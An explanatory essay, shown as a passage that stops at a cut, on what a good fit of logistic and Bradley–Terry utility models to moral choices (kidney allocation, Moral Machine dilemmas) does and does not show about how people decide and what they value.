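# What a Good Fit of a Simple Utility Model to Moral Choices Does and Does Not Reveal

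## How a utility model is fitted to moral choices

In moral preference elicitation, researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between options that differ in morally important ways, then fit a statistical model to their answers. The options may be patients who need the same kidney, or groups of people in the path of a self-driving car. The usual model assigns each option a utility, which is a weighted sum of a few of its features, and predicts that people will mostly choose the option with the higher utility. Some researchers fit such models to study moral judgment, others to build software that decides as people would want it to. Both groups infer the weights from people's choices, then use the weights to draw conclusions about those people.

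In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online participants pairs of patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. For example, patient A might gain two decades of life from the transplant, have no child dependents and have drunk no alcohol before the diagnosis, while patient B would gain one decade, has two child dependents and had two drinks a day.

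Suppose a model fitted to a participant's earlier answers predicts that they will pick A, and they do. Someone who gives the kidney to whoever drank less, without considering dependents, would also pick A, so the correct prediction doesn't show that this participant cares more about years of life than about dependents. To understand what it does show, we need to know how the model makes its predictions.

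### From two patients to a probability

The modeller first describes each patient with a short list of numbers, called features, and someone has to choose which features to include. Boerstler and colleagues used the three features above plus the number of past serious crimes. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted weights for breaking ties in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, health behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The researchers kept the top three. Their model therefore had no weight for dependents, so fitting it could not have shown that anyone cared about them.

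A weight is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to a patient's utility. The weights below are invented for the example.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Drinks per day | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Utility difference | | | | | +0.6 |

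Patient A comes out 0.6 ahead. If people always chose the higher utility, that would settle the matter, but people given the same pair on different days sometimes switch, and two people who agree on most pairs will disagree on some. So the model adds a random term to each patient's utility. Write *V* for the weighted sum and *ε* for the random term. The person chooses A whenever

$$V_A + \varepsilon_A > V_B + \varepsilon_B .$$

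This is a random utility model. To get a probability out of it, the modeller has to say how the random terms behave. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability of choosing A takes a simple form, the logistic function of the utility difference:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}} .$$

A difference of 0.6 gives a probability of about 0.65, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. If A had drunk as much as B, the extra decade and the two children would have cancelled out exactly, and the model would have predicted a probability of 0.5.

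Researchers agree less on what the noise represents than on the formula. According to the background paper for the economist Daniel McFadden's 2000 Nobel Prize, psychologists have treated the individual's choice as random, whereas McFadden treated it as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, each of whom chooses once. The 0.65 could therefore describe one person who would pick A on 65 occasions out of 100, or 100 people with fixed preferences, 65 of whom favour A.

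### Finding the weights

In practice nobody knows the weights in advance. The modeller has choice data, a record of the pairs and of the patient picked from each, and looks for the weights that make those picks most probable. This is maximum likelihood. Say a person has answered three pairs, and some candidate set of weights gives the answers actually picked probabilities of 0.65, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product, 0.234, is the likelihood of the three answers under those weights. Pure guessing would give 0.125. A computer tries other weights until it can raise the product no further. With hundreds of answers the product becomes vanishingly small, so software adds up logarithms instead:

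$$\log L = \sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right],$$

where *p* is the model's probability for A in each pair, and *y* is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise.

Readers who know some statistics will recognise logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Boerstler and colleagues write their model in just that form. The log of the odds that A wins equals the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight, and a drink counts the same whichever patient drank it. The model is also the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option *i* a positive strength *π* and sets

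$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} .$$

With *π* = *e*<sup>*V*</sup>, the Bradley–Terry model becomes the logistic formula above. A logistic regression on feature differences, without a constant term, is therefore a Bradley–Terry model with features. Developers of AI chatbots use the same formula, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026).

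A utility model can also leave out features and give each option its own strength. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 judges per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The fitted strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59 wins. The fit is close but cannot be exact, because under the model the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. That product is 1.70 × 1.38 = 2.35, but 72 wins give odds of 2.57. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so the model has two free numbers to fit three proportions.

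The actual survey constrained the model much more tightly. Three attributes with two values each made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs, and 289 people judged every pair. A model that gives each profile its own strength has seven free parameters to reproduce 28 proportions. The version with features has one weight for each of the three attributes, plus a random deviation for each profile. A close fit with so few parameters is a real finding about the answers, because the model could not have reproduced many other possible patterns. For example, it cannot reproduce a cycle in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

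The method developed over about half a century. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that our impression of a thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that the share of judgments ranking one thing above another measures the distance between them. He assumed normally distributed noise, which gives the probit curve, slightly different from the logistic. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. McFadden then connected it to the economic theory of utility maximisation and made it practical for analysing data on things like travel and housing. Hamilton and colleagues note that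 logit and probit fits are usually very similar, so the choice between them rarely matters for prediction.

### How good is the fit?

Moral judgments were among the first things measured in this way. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. From the fitted scale, he calculated that 83 per cent should rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Predictions for other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9.

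Thurstone was checking the scale against the same answers that had produced it. A model with enough adjustable parameters can pass that sort of check by memorising the answers, including any flukes. Modellers now address this by testing on held-out data, which are choices they did not use for fitting. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used answers to the Moral Machine, a website that poses dilemmas about self-driving cars. They fitted their model to each respondent's first eight judgments and tested it on the remaining five. Success on held-out choices rules out memorising, but it does not show that the model would predict choices in other kinds of dilemma, because the held-out dilemmas come from the same generator as the rest.

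Researchers report fit in several ways. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person picked the option that the model rated more likely. It is easy to understand but crude, because correct predictions made at 51 per cent and 99 per cent count equally. Log-likelihood, the quantity from the fitting step, takes confidence into account, so a wrong prediction made at 95 per cent lowers it about three times as much as one made at 65 per cent. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil explain it for medical tests as the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For kidney choices, AUC compares a randomly drawn pair of patients in which the participant chose the one on the left with a randomly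 drawn pair in which the participant chose the one on the right. It is the chance that the model gave "left" a higher probability in the first pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

None of these measures shows whether the weights themselves are right, which depends partly on whether they are identified. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single value for it. If no patient in the survey had a criminal record, any weight on past crimes would fit equally well, however many answers were collected. If each extra child always came with exactly one extra decade of life to gain, the answers would determine the sum of those two weights but not how it is split between them. Good survey design avoids such cases, and Boerstler and colleagues drew most of their feature values at random.

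The model also leaves the zero point and unit of utility arbitrary. Adding 10 to every patient's utility doesn't change the differences between patients, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities. This is why Fang and colleagues call the model identifiable only up to an additive constant. A patient's utility is high or low only relative to another patient's. The unit is a convention because the logistic formula sets the size of the noise in advance, and the weights are estimated relative to it. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone picks an arbitrary origin, uses the spread of one item's fluctuations as the unit, and calls the resulting psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

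### Three claims

Someone who reports that a utility model fits moral choices well may be making any of three claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts choices. For a new pair of patients of the same kind, its prediction will usually match the person's choice, or come close to the share of people who choose a given patient. Researchers can test this directly on held-out data.

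A stronger claim is that the model describes how people decide, by weighing each feature, adding up the results and comparing the totals. Kim and colleagues write that their model "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas". Their evidence includes response times as well as the model's predictions. In 22,451 judgments by American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model rated the options as nearly equal. This gives the claim some support, but close calls would probably also slow down people who decide in other ways.

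Interviews make the process look less uniform. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, found that participants disagreed about which features were relevant at all. Many counted dependents in a patient's favour, and some of them gave priority to patients with young dependents. Some participants treated waiting time as a threshold after learning that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. A fixed weight per year of waiting cannot represent a threshold, even if it predicts most of the same answers. Boerstler and colleagues caution that the best-fitting model for a participant may not be the one the participant uses. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to derive the Bradley–Terry formula, from axioms of choice to sudden-death play-offs and the game of conkers, so we can hardly tell from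 the formula's success which process produced the choices.

The strongest claim is that the weights represent what people value, meaning what they think matters and would endorse as a reason for choosing. Kim and colleagues also make this claim when they call the fitted weights "moral principles" and speak of inferring a person's moral values from them. Thurstone was more careful. He claimed only to measure the seriousness of offences "as judged", and allowed that the students' ranking might be quite wrong by some other standard.

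Freedman and colleagues also caution against reading too much into one of their results. A 30-year-old who seldom drank and had no other health problems received a score of 1, while an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission received 0.236. The gap reflects how rarely people passed over the healthier patient. The researchers say it does not mean that saving that patient is more than four times as important. If two patients were alike except that one would live a month longer, and nearly everyone gave that patient the kidney, the fitted gap between their scores would be enormous even though they differed by only one month of life.

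## How well simple models predict moral choices

The easiest of the three claims to test is that a model predicts choices. The Moral Machine website has supplied the most data for this, about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. In each dilemma, a self-driving car is about to kill one of two groups, and the respondent decides which. The groups can include twenty kinds of character, such as girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. They may be crossing legally or illegally, and the car may have to swerve to spare them. These features combine into millions of different dilemmas.

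Kim and colleagues reduced the characters and circumstances to 18 abstract features, such as female, elderly or non-human. A female doctor's utility is the weight for being female plus the weight for being a doctor. The eight answers used for fitting are too few to determine one person's 18 weights, so they used a hierarchical model, which also uses everyone else's answers. It assumes that individual weights are normally distributed around a group average, and it estimates the average, the spread and the correlations together with each person's weights. If people who favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, one answer about an infant shifts the estimates of both weights.

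The researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents and compared the full model's predictions of held-out answers with those of three simpler models. The first used one set of character weights for everybody, the second used one set of abstract-feature weights for everybody, and the third estimated each person's weights separately. Abstract features, individual weights and information shared across respondents each improved the predictions. Because all four models were weighted sums, the comparison could show which weighted sum predicts best, but not that people decide by computing one.

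The approach also works on other data. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) refitted the model to a German experiment in which 201 people drove a virtual car towards unavoidable obstacles. With only six features, the model predicted 82 per cent of held-out choices. Because each person made so few choices, accuracy depended partly on the distributions that Sivill assumed for the weights before seeing any data. Accuracy reached 85.5 per cent when the model also used people's answers to general ethical questions.

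### Fifteen million choices

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a later, much larger test, using the 15.2 million Moral Machine choices in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. The researchers' "deontological" model contained only two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally. Their "utilitarian" model gave each kind of character a utility and added up the utilities on each side. A hybrid model combined the two. They also trained a neural network that could combine the same inputs in any way that helped. For a given dilemma, each model made the same prediction for every respondent. The researchers tested the models on held-out dilemmas.

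| Model | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 2 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Summed utilities | 20 | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Lookup table of actual answers | – | 0.804 | 0.890 |

The hybrid's accuracy came within 1.2 percentage points of the network's with less than a hundredth as many parameters. Adding two-way and three-way interactions between the hybrid's features, and letting an algorithm discard the useless ones, barely improved accuracy, which stayed between 0.757 and 0.759. Simple models also need much less data. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier analysis of 12.5 million choices, found that networks overtook the choice models only at around 100,000 choices, far more than a laboratory study collects.

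Results like these show that people's answers have considerable structure in common. The hybrid correctly predicted about three in four answers to dilemmas outside its training data, using no information about the respondents. Both kinds of feature contribute to its accuracy, which falls from 0.756 to 0.719 without the two rules and to 0.630 without the characters.

The data can also rule out poorer models. In the earlier analysis, a model that gave every character equal weight scored only 0.571, partly because it cannot predict a choice when both sides have the same number of characters. People's answers to those dilemmas were still predictable, so people were not just counting lives. These findings apply to the kind of dilemma the website offered. Its designers built many dilemmas around a single contrast, such as old against young or fat against fit, which left respondents little else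 to base a choice on.

### How much was there to predict?

The highest possible accuracy here is below 1, so 0.756 is better than it may sound. If 70 per cent of people save the girl in some dilemma, a model that makes the same prediction for everybody can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The lookup table in the last row gives the majority's answer to each dilemma, which is the best such a model can do. Its score of 0.804 is somewhat inflated, because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. If only one person faced a dilemma, for example, the table always matches that person's answer.

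The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues turned this thought into a measure. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}} .$$

The baseline is a naive prediction that any sensible model should beat. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so researchers estimate it with a flexible machine-learning model. For the hybrid, take coin-flipping as the baseline and the neural network as the estimate of the best possible. The errors are 0.5 for the coin, 0.244 for the hybrid and 0.232 for the network, so completeness is

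$$\frac{0.500 - 0.244}{0.500 - 0.232} = \frac{0.256}{0.268} \approx 0.955 .$$

By this measure, the 22 weights account for about 95 per cent of what was predictable. The two rules alone account for 49 per cent, and the summed utilities account for 82 per cent.

The hybrid's completeness depends on the ceiling and the measure of fit. It drops to 84 per cent with the lookup table as the ceiling. Measured by log-likelihood, it is about 86 per cent even with the network as the ceiling. Completeness also depends on the information the models receive. Neither the hybrid nor the network received any about the respondent, so differences between people count as unpredictable here, although a model with individual weights might predict some of them.

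More recent models have not predicted moral choices much better. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Moral Machine choices by people who had also filled in the site's survey. It had about 104,000 parameters and correctly predicted 77.1 per cent of choices in 1.7 million held-out scenarios. A larger version reached 77.5 per cent. We can't convert these figures into completeness without a suitable baseline. In one of their analyses, the group favoured by the model's weights was on the same side in 77.7 per cent of scenarios. If people's choices were similarly lopsided, always picking that side would have been much more accurate than guessing at random.

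Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a large language model further on ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted Moral Machine answers well even though the Moral Machine was not among those experiments.

### What the average hid

In one dilemma, the car is heading for a man crossing illegally and can avoid him only by swerving into a cat crossing legally. The 2019 choice model predicted that 69 per cent of people would save the cat, but only 31 per cent did. In the larger dataset, too, the hybrid's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas of this kind. In one of them, the hybrid predicted 70 per cent, but the data showed 30 per cent.

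The hybrid made this mistake because a weighted sum applies the same penalties whether the alternative is a person or an animal. The man loses points for crossing illegally and again because the car must swerve to save him. These penalties had to be large enough to account for choices between people, and together they outweighed the difference in utility between a man and a cat.

Errors like this hardly affect overall accuracy. When 70 per cent of people save the man and the model picks the cat, it gets 30 per cent of the answers right instead of 70. If one choice in a hundred came from such dilemmas, fixing all of these errors would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

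Such errors are hard to find by listing the dilemmas where prediction and data differ most, because in a dataset this large many of those differences are flukes. The hybrid's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents chose to kill the people. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did. The hybrid's prediction of 11.5 per cent was probably more accurate than the recorded figure.

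Let *f* be the true share of people choosing one side in a dilemma, *g* the simple model's prediction, and *y* the observed answer, which equals *f* plus noise with variance *σ*². Then the average squared gap between data and model is

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the model's real error and the second is noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid with the neural network instead of the raw data. This comparison removes *σ*² and adds the network's own error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model would have avoided.

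The researchers then read the largest disagreements, looked for what the dilemmas had in common, and added features to the model. The first round added six features, including one for choices between humans and animals and one for old versus young, and accuracy rose from 0.756 to 0.760. After four rounds it reached 0.768 and matched the network, but by then the model had more than 200 weights instead of 22.

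The additions also changed what the weights mean. In the final model, a man's weight is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333. A separate term of 1.034 now favours the humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, so the individual weights no longer need to capture that preference. In the model that the algorithm built from interactions, the weights are 0.692 for a man and 0.152 for a dog. The two models differ in accuracy by about one percentage point. Someone who took each weight as the worth of a character would conclude from the final model that respondents value men and dogs about equally, and from the interaction model that they value a man four and a half times as much as a dog.

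Human averages from the same website now serve as a standard for AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises each language model's choices as nine average effects, one per factor, such as age or legality, and measures how far these are from the human averages. A language model could match all nine averages and still choose, in an individual case, to run over a man to save a cat.

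The method for finding such errors no longer requires millions of answers to the same kind of question. Binz and colleagues improved a model of how fewer than 100 people chose between products by using Centaur in place of a specially trained network. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz, Rmus and colleagues also automated the revisions by having a language model propose them.

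### Could the model have failed?

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit alone is weak evidence for a theory with adjustable parameters. We also need to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any of them were plausible. Fifteen million choices are enough data to rule outcomes out, but a weighted sum can fit a preference for saving either the young or the old by changing the sign of a weight. Finding either preference is therefore no evidence for the weighted sum itself.

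Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a measure of how much a model rules out. They generate many datasets that obey a minimal rule, such as preferring more money to less, and fit the model to each. For each dataset, they divide the model's remaining error by the error of a naive baseline. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. At 0 the model can fit anything, and at 1 it never improves on the baseline. Completeness, which measures how well the model fits the real data, is one minus the same ratio for those data, after subtracting the unavoidable error from both errors. A good fit is impressive when a model scores high on both measures, because the model then fits the real data well and the invented data poorly.

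The number of parameters is a poor measure of how restrictive a model is. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a three-parameter version of prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gambles. It fitted the real answers almost completely, but it fitted most of the invented ones nearly as well. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extended the measure of restrictiveness to AI systems that make predictions. On data about consumer products, an AI agent that writes and runs its own code was less restrictive than standard logit models. So if a logit model and such an agent fitted some choices equally well, we would learn more from the logit model's fit.

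But the invented data have to be plausible. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) proves that when the data are nearly random and error is measured in one common way, every refutable model looks fully restrictive. For choices between options with several attributes, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) requires that an option that is better in every respect is chosen at least half the time, and that improving an option never makes people choose it less often. Applying these rules to kidney patients would mean first deciding whether having children makes a patient "better", which is one of the things the survey is meant to measure.

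Agrawal and colleagues did not calculate restrictiveness, but their hybrid does rule out some patterns of choice. For example, if the same adult is added to both sides, the adult's utility cancels and the choice should stay the same. In the Moral Machine data, it sometimes changed. When the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64 per cent of people saved him rather than an old man, but only 52 per cent saved the boy's side when a man was added to each side. When the boy was crossing legally, 88 per cent saved his side with or without the added men.

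The researchers had found this pattern by searching the data, so they tested it and two others in new experiments with about 2,000 people recruited online. They registered their predictions in advance. In the experiment about children, they predicted a difference in four comparisons and found it in three. They predicted no difference in eight others and found none in seven of those.

In the second pattern, criminals seemed to lose the priority over animals that people normally get. When the car was heading for someone crossing legally, 89 per cent of participants saved an ordinary man rather than a dog, but only 65 per cent saved a criminal. All 18 comparisons of this kind showed a significant difference.

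The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. Participants treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but treated women and athletes more as if they were crossing legally. All eight predictions about this pattern held.

These experiments come much closer to meeting Roberts and Pashler's standard, because the predictions could have failed and one or two did. They confirm patterns in what people choose, but not the reasons for those patterns. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants excused children who were too young to know they were doing wrong, but some participants may instead have blamed the adult for leading the child into the road.

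## Why different ways of deciding can fit equally well

A pattern that holds up in new experiments doesn't show why people chose as they did. A formula that predicts every one of a person's choices doesn't show why they made them either, as an invented example illustrates.

### Someone who never trades

A person might compare kidney patients by checking four features in strict order, stopping at the first difference. The patient with more child dependents gets the kidney. If the numbers are equal, the person compares decades of life gained, then general health, then years on the waiting list. This is a lexicographic rule, so called because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs. No advantage on a lower feature can make up for a disadvantage on a higher one, so this person never trades one feature against another.

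Suppose each feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and higher is always better. Now give the features weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1:

$$V = 27 \times \text{dependents} + 9 \times \text{decades} + 3 \times \text{health} + 1 \times \text{years waiting} .$$

One extra dependent adds 27 points, while the other three features together can add at most 2 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 26, so a patient with more dependents always gets the higher utility. Likewise, the second feature outweighs the last two because 9 is more than 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, and the third outweighs the fourth because 3 is more than 2 × 1 = 2. The 81 possible patients therefore get different utilities, from 0 to 80, in the person's order, and the model reproduces all 3,240 choices between different patients.

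A second person who really did add up the features using these weights would make the same 3,240 choices. The two people are observationally equivalent, so no amount of choice data from this survey could tell them apart. Yet the second person would let 28 years on the waiting list make up for not having a child dependent, while the first would not accept any number of years. The choices don't even determine how the second person trades one feature for another, because weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 produce the same order.

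The two people can choose differently when the lowest-ranked feature has a wider range. Suppose waiting time runs from 0 to 10 years. Patient A is one step healthier, patient B has waited ten years longer, and they are otherwise alike. The strict-order person picks A, but the model gives B 10 points and A 3. In a second case, B has again waited ten years longer, but would also gain two more decades and is two steps healthier than A. The model then gives B 34 points and A 27, even though A has an extra child.

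A modeller who collected new choices over the wider range could restore the model's fit with weights of 99, 33, 11 and 1. A child would then seem to be worth 99 years of waiting instead of 27, even though the person decides as before. If the survey measured years of life gained in ever finer steps, no finite weight would be large enough, because even the smallest difference in life gained would still have to outweigh everything ranked below it.

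The choices also don't determine the size of the weights. Two patients who differ only by one year of waiting have a utility difference of 1, so the logistic formula gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.73. Doubling all the weights raises this to 0.88, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99995. Because the person always chooses the same way, every increase improves the likelihood and there is no best value. The fitting software stops at an arbitrary point, or where a built-in penalty on large weights makes it stop.

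A real model can predict well without matching the rule exactly, because most pairs are easy to predict. If a survey draws patients at random, dependents alone decide 67.5 per cent of the pairs. Decades of life decide another 22.5 per cent and health 7.5 per cent, which leaves 2.5 per cent for waiting time. The table shows how often different weights match the strict-order person, with a tie counted as half a match.

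| Weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| 27, 9, 3, 1 | 100% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 88.5% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 75.5% |

Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe someone who makes trade-offs freely, since two extra decades of life make up for one fewer child. A model that gets close to 90 per cent of choices right could therefore describe someone who makes trade-offs freely even though the actual person refuses to make any.

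### What the study of clinicians found

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they studied how clinicians turn test scores and symptoms into a diagnosis. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed giving a clinician a fixed set of numbers about each patient and fitting a weighted sum to the clinician's judgments. If the sum predicted the judgments closely, Hoffman considered it an adequate description of the "mental process", by which he meant whatever function connects the information to the judgments and "nothing more". He set aside what the clinician experiences and what happens in the brain.

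The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. A paramorph has the same chemical composition as the mineral it formed from but a different crystal structure. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a clinician's judgments even if the clinician reaches them differently.

Hoffman also showed that weights can mislead when features are correlated. In one example, a clinician's judgments correlate 0.4 with one piece of information and 0 with a second, and the two pieces correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second weight depends only on these three correlations, so it would be −0.566 even if the clinician had never seen the second piece. Drawing feature values at random, as Boerstler and colleagues mostly did, protects against this particular error.

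Later work showed that the weights often hardly matter for prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) discussed models whose weights had not been fitted, including models that weight every feature equally, and these still beat clinicians' intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a rule that compares how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. In one dataset, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The rule's accuracy does not show that couples judge their own happiness by subtracting one number from the other.

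Dawes predicted outcomes and Hoffman predicted judgments, but the arithmetic is similar. As long as each feature counts in the right direction, very different sets of weights rank most options in the same order. Equal weights match even the strict-order person's choices three times out of four.

This makes other ways of judging hard to detect. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on clinicians who judged mental disorder from personality-test profiles. Earlier researchers had looked for departures from the weighted sum and found little. According to the paper, this was partly because they had lacked good alternatives to compare it with. Models that also took account of how widely the scores in a profile were scattered fitted the judgments better.

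### Rules for choosing between patients

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, offer a stronger competing model for kidney choices. They reanalysed the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which had 15 and 40 participants and averaged well over 300 usable answers per person. They fitted every model to each participant separately because people's moral judgments differ so much. They trained each model on 70 per cent of a participant's answers, tested it on the rest, and did this for 20 random splits.

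Their own model has two stages. First, an editing rule turns each feature of a patient into a score. The rule can ignore the feature, treat all numbers of dependents above zero alike, or give each extra year of life less credit than the last. It can also depend on the value of another feature. The second stage adds up the scores and compares the patients. If every editing rule is linear and the second stage uses the logistic formula, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

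The researchers compared this with about ten other models. One was a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. It uses response times as well as answers. The researchers also created five simulated deciders with known rules and had each make 1,000 choices. The table gives average accuracy on held-out choices for some of the models.

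| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |
| Two-stage rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Three different accounts of how people decide are thus within two percentage points of each other on real participants. The decision tree, which reaches a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions, did clearly worse. That may only show that trees learn badly from a few hundred answers, because the tree did no better on the simulated deciders, even though some of them followed a series of if-then rules.

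A weighted sum can predict choices well even when they were made in another way. None of the five simulated deciders added up weighted feature values as logistic regression does, but logistic regression still predicted 85 per cent of their choices. One decider gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. Another preferred patients with dependents and used life gained and waiting time only to break ties. A third counted how many features favoured each patient.

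The two-stage model did better on these deciders, at 89 per cent. For the decider with the points, the model's fitted scores also jumped at the first dependent and at six years of waiting, where the researchers had put the jumps, so the method can find thresholds that exist.

### Is the better story the true one?

Cousins and colleagues claim that their models are more faithful to how people decide. They illustrate this with participant P4. In the fitted model, P4 cares most about dependents and alcohol and hardly at all about past crimes. Going from no dependents to one matters much more than going from one to two, and decades of life gained matter only for a patient with no dependents. Logistic regression captured the ranking of the features but not the threshold or the interaction.

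The two-stage model is a more human account than four weights, and it may be correct, but P4's choices give it little support. It predicted 78 per cent of P4's held-out choices and logistic regression predicted 76 per cent, but both figures varied by 4 or 5 points between random splits. If P4 gave an average number of answers, the two-point difference is only two or three choices out of about 115. A better test would offer P4 new pairs in which one patient has two children and the other has one child but drinks slightly less. Someone who treats all parents alike would pick the lighter drinker, but someone who counts each child might not.

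Average accuracy does not support the claim either. The two-stage model contains logistic regression as a special case, but its extra flexibility did not improve accuracy in the first study and improved it by only one percentage point in the second. On the simulated deciders, the improvement was four points. Real participants may rely on thresholds less than the simulated deciders did, or features with only three levels may have made their thresholds hard to detect.

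The researchers derive their model from five axioms. The first is that the order of presentation makes no difference. The second, weak transitivity, is that the probability of choosing A over C is a continuous function of the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. The third is that for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient over whom the first is chosen with exactly that probability. The last two limit how features interact. In the simpler version, the effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one alone.

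These axioms constrain choice probabilities, not the steps a person goes through, so a proof that certain choices fit the two-stage form cannot show that anyone used two stages. The researchers prove that for a countable set of options, the first axiom alone lets us write any pattern of choices as a function of the difference between two scores. For example, if three patients have scores of 1, 2 and 4, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Each difference identifies one pair, so the function can return whatever answer the person gave for that pair.

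The other axioms do exclude some possibilities, including decision rules the model is supposed to capture. Someone who is certain to choose A over B and C over B could still choose either A or C when offered both. Weak transitivity therefore fails for people who are certain of their choices, such as the strict-order person, a conflict acknowledged in the proof. A finite survey also cannot satisfy the third axiom, because 81 patients cannot produce every probability between 0 and 1.

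Counting causes a further problem. Suppose three patients score as follows on three features:

| | Dependents | Decades gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Patient C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

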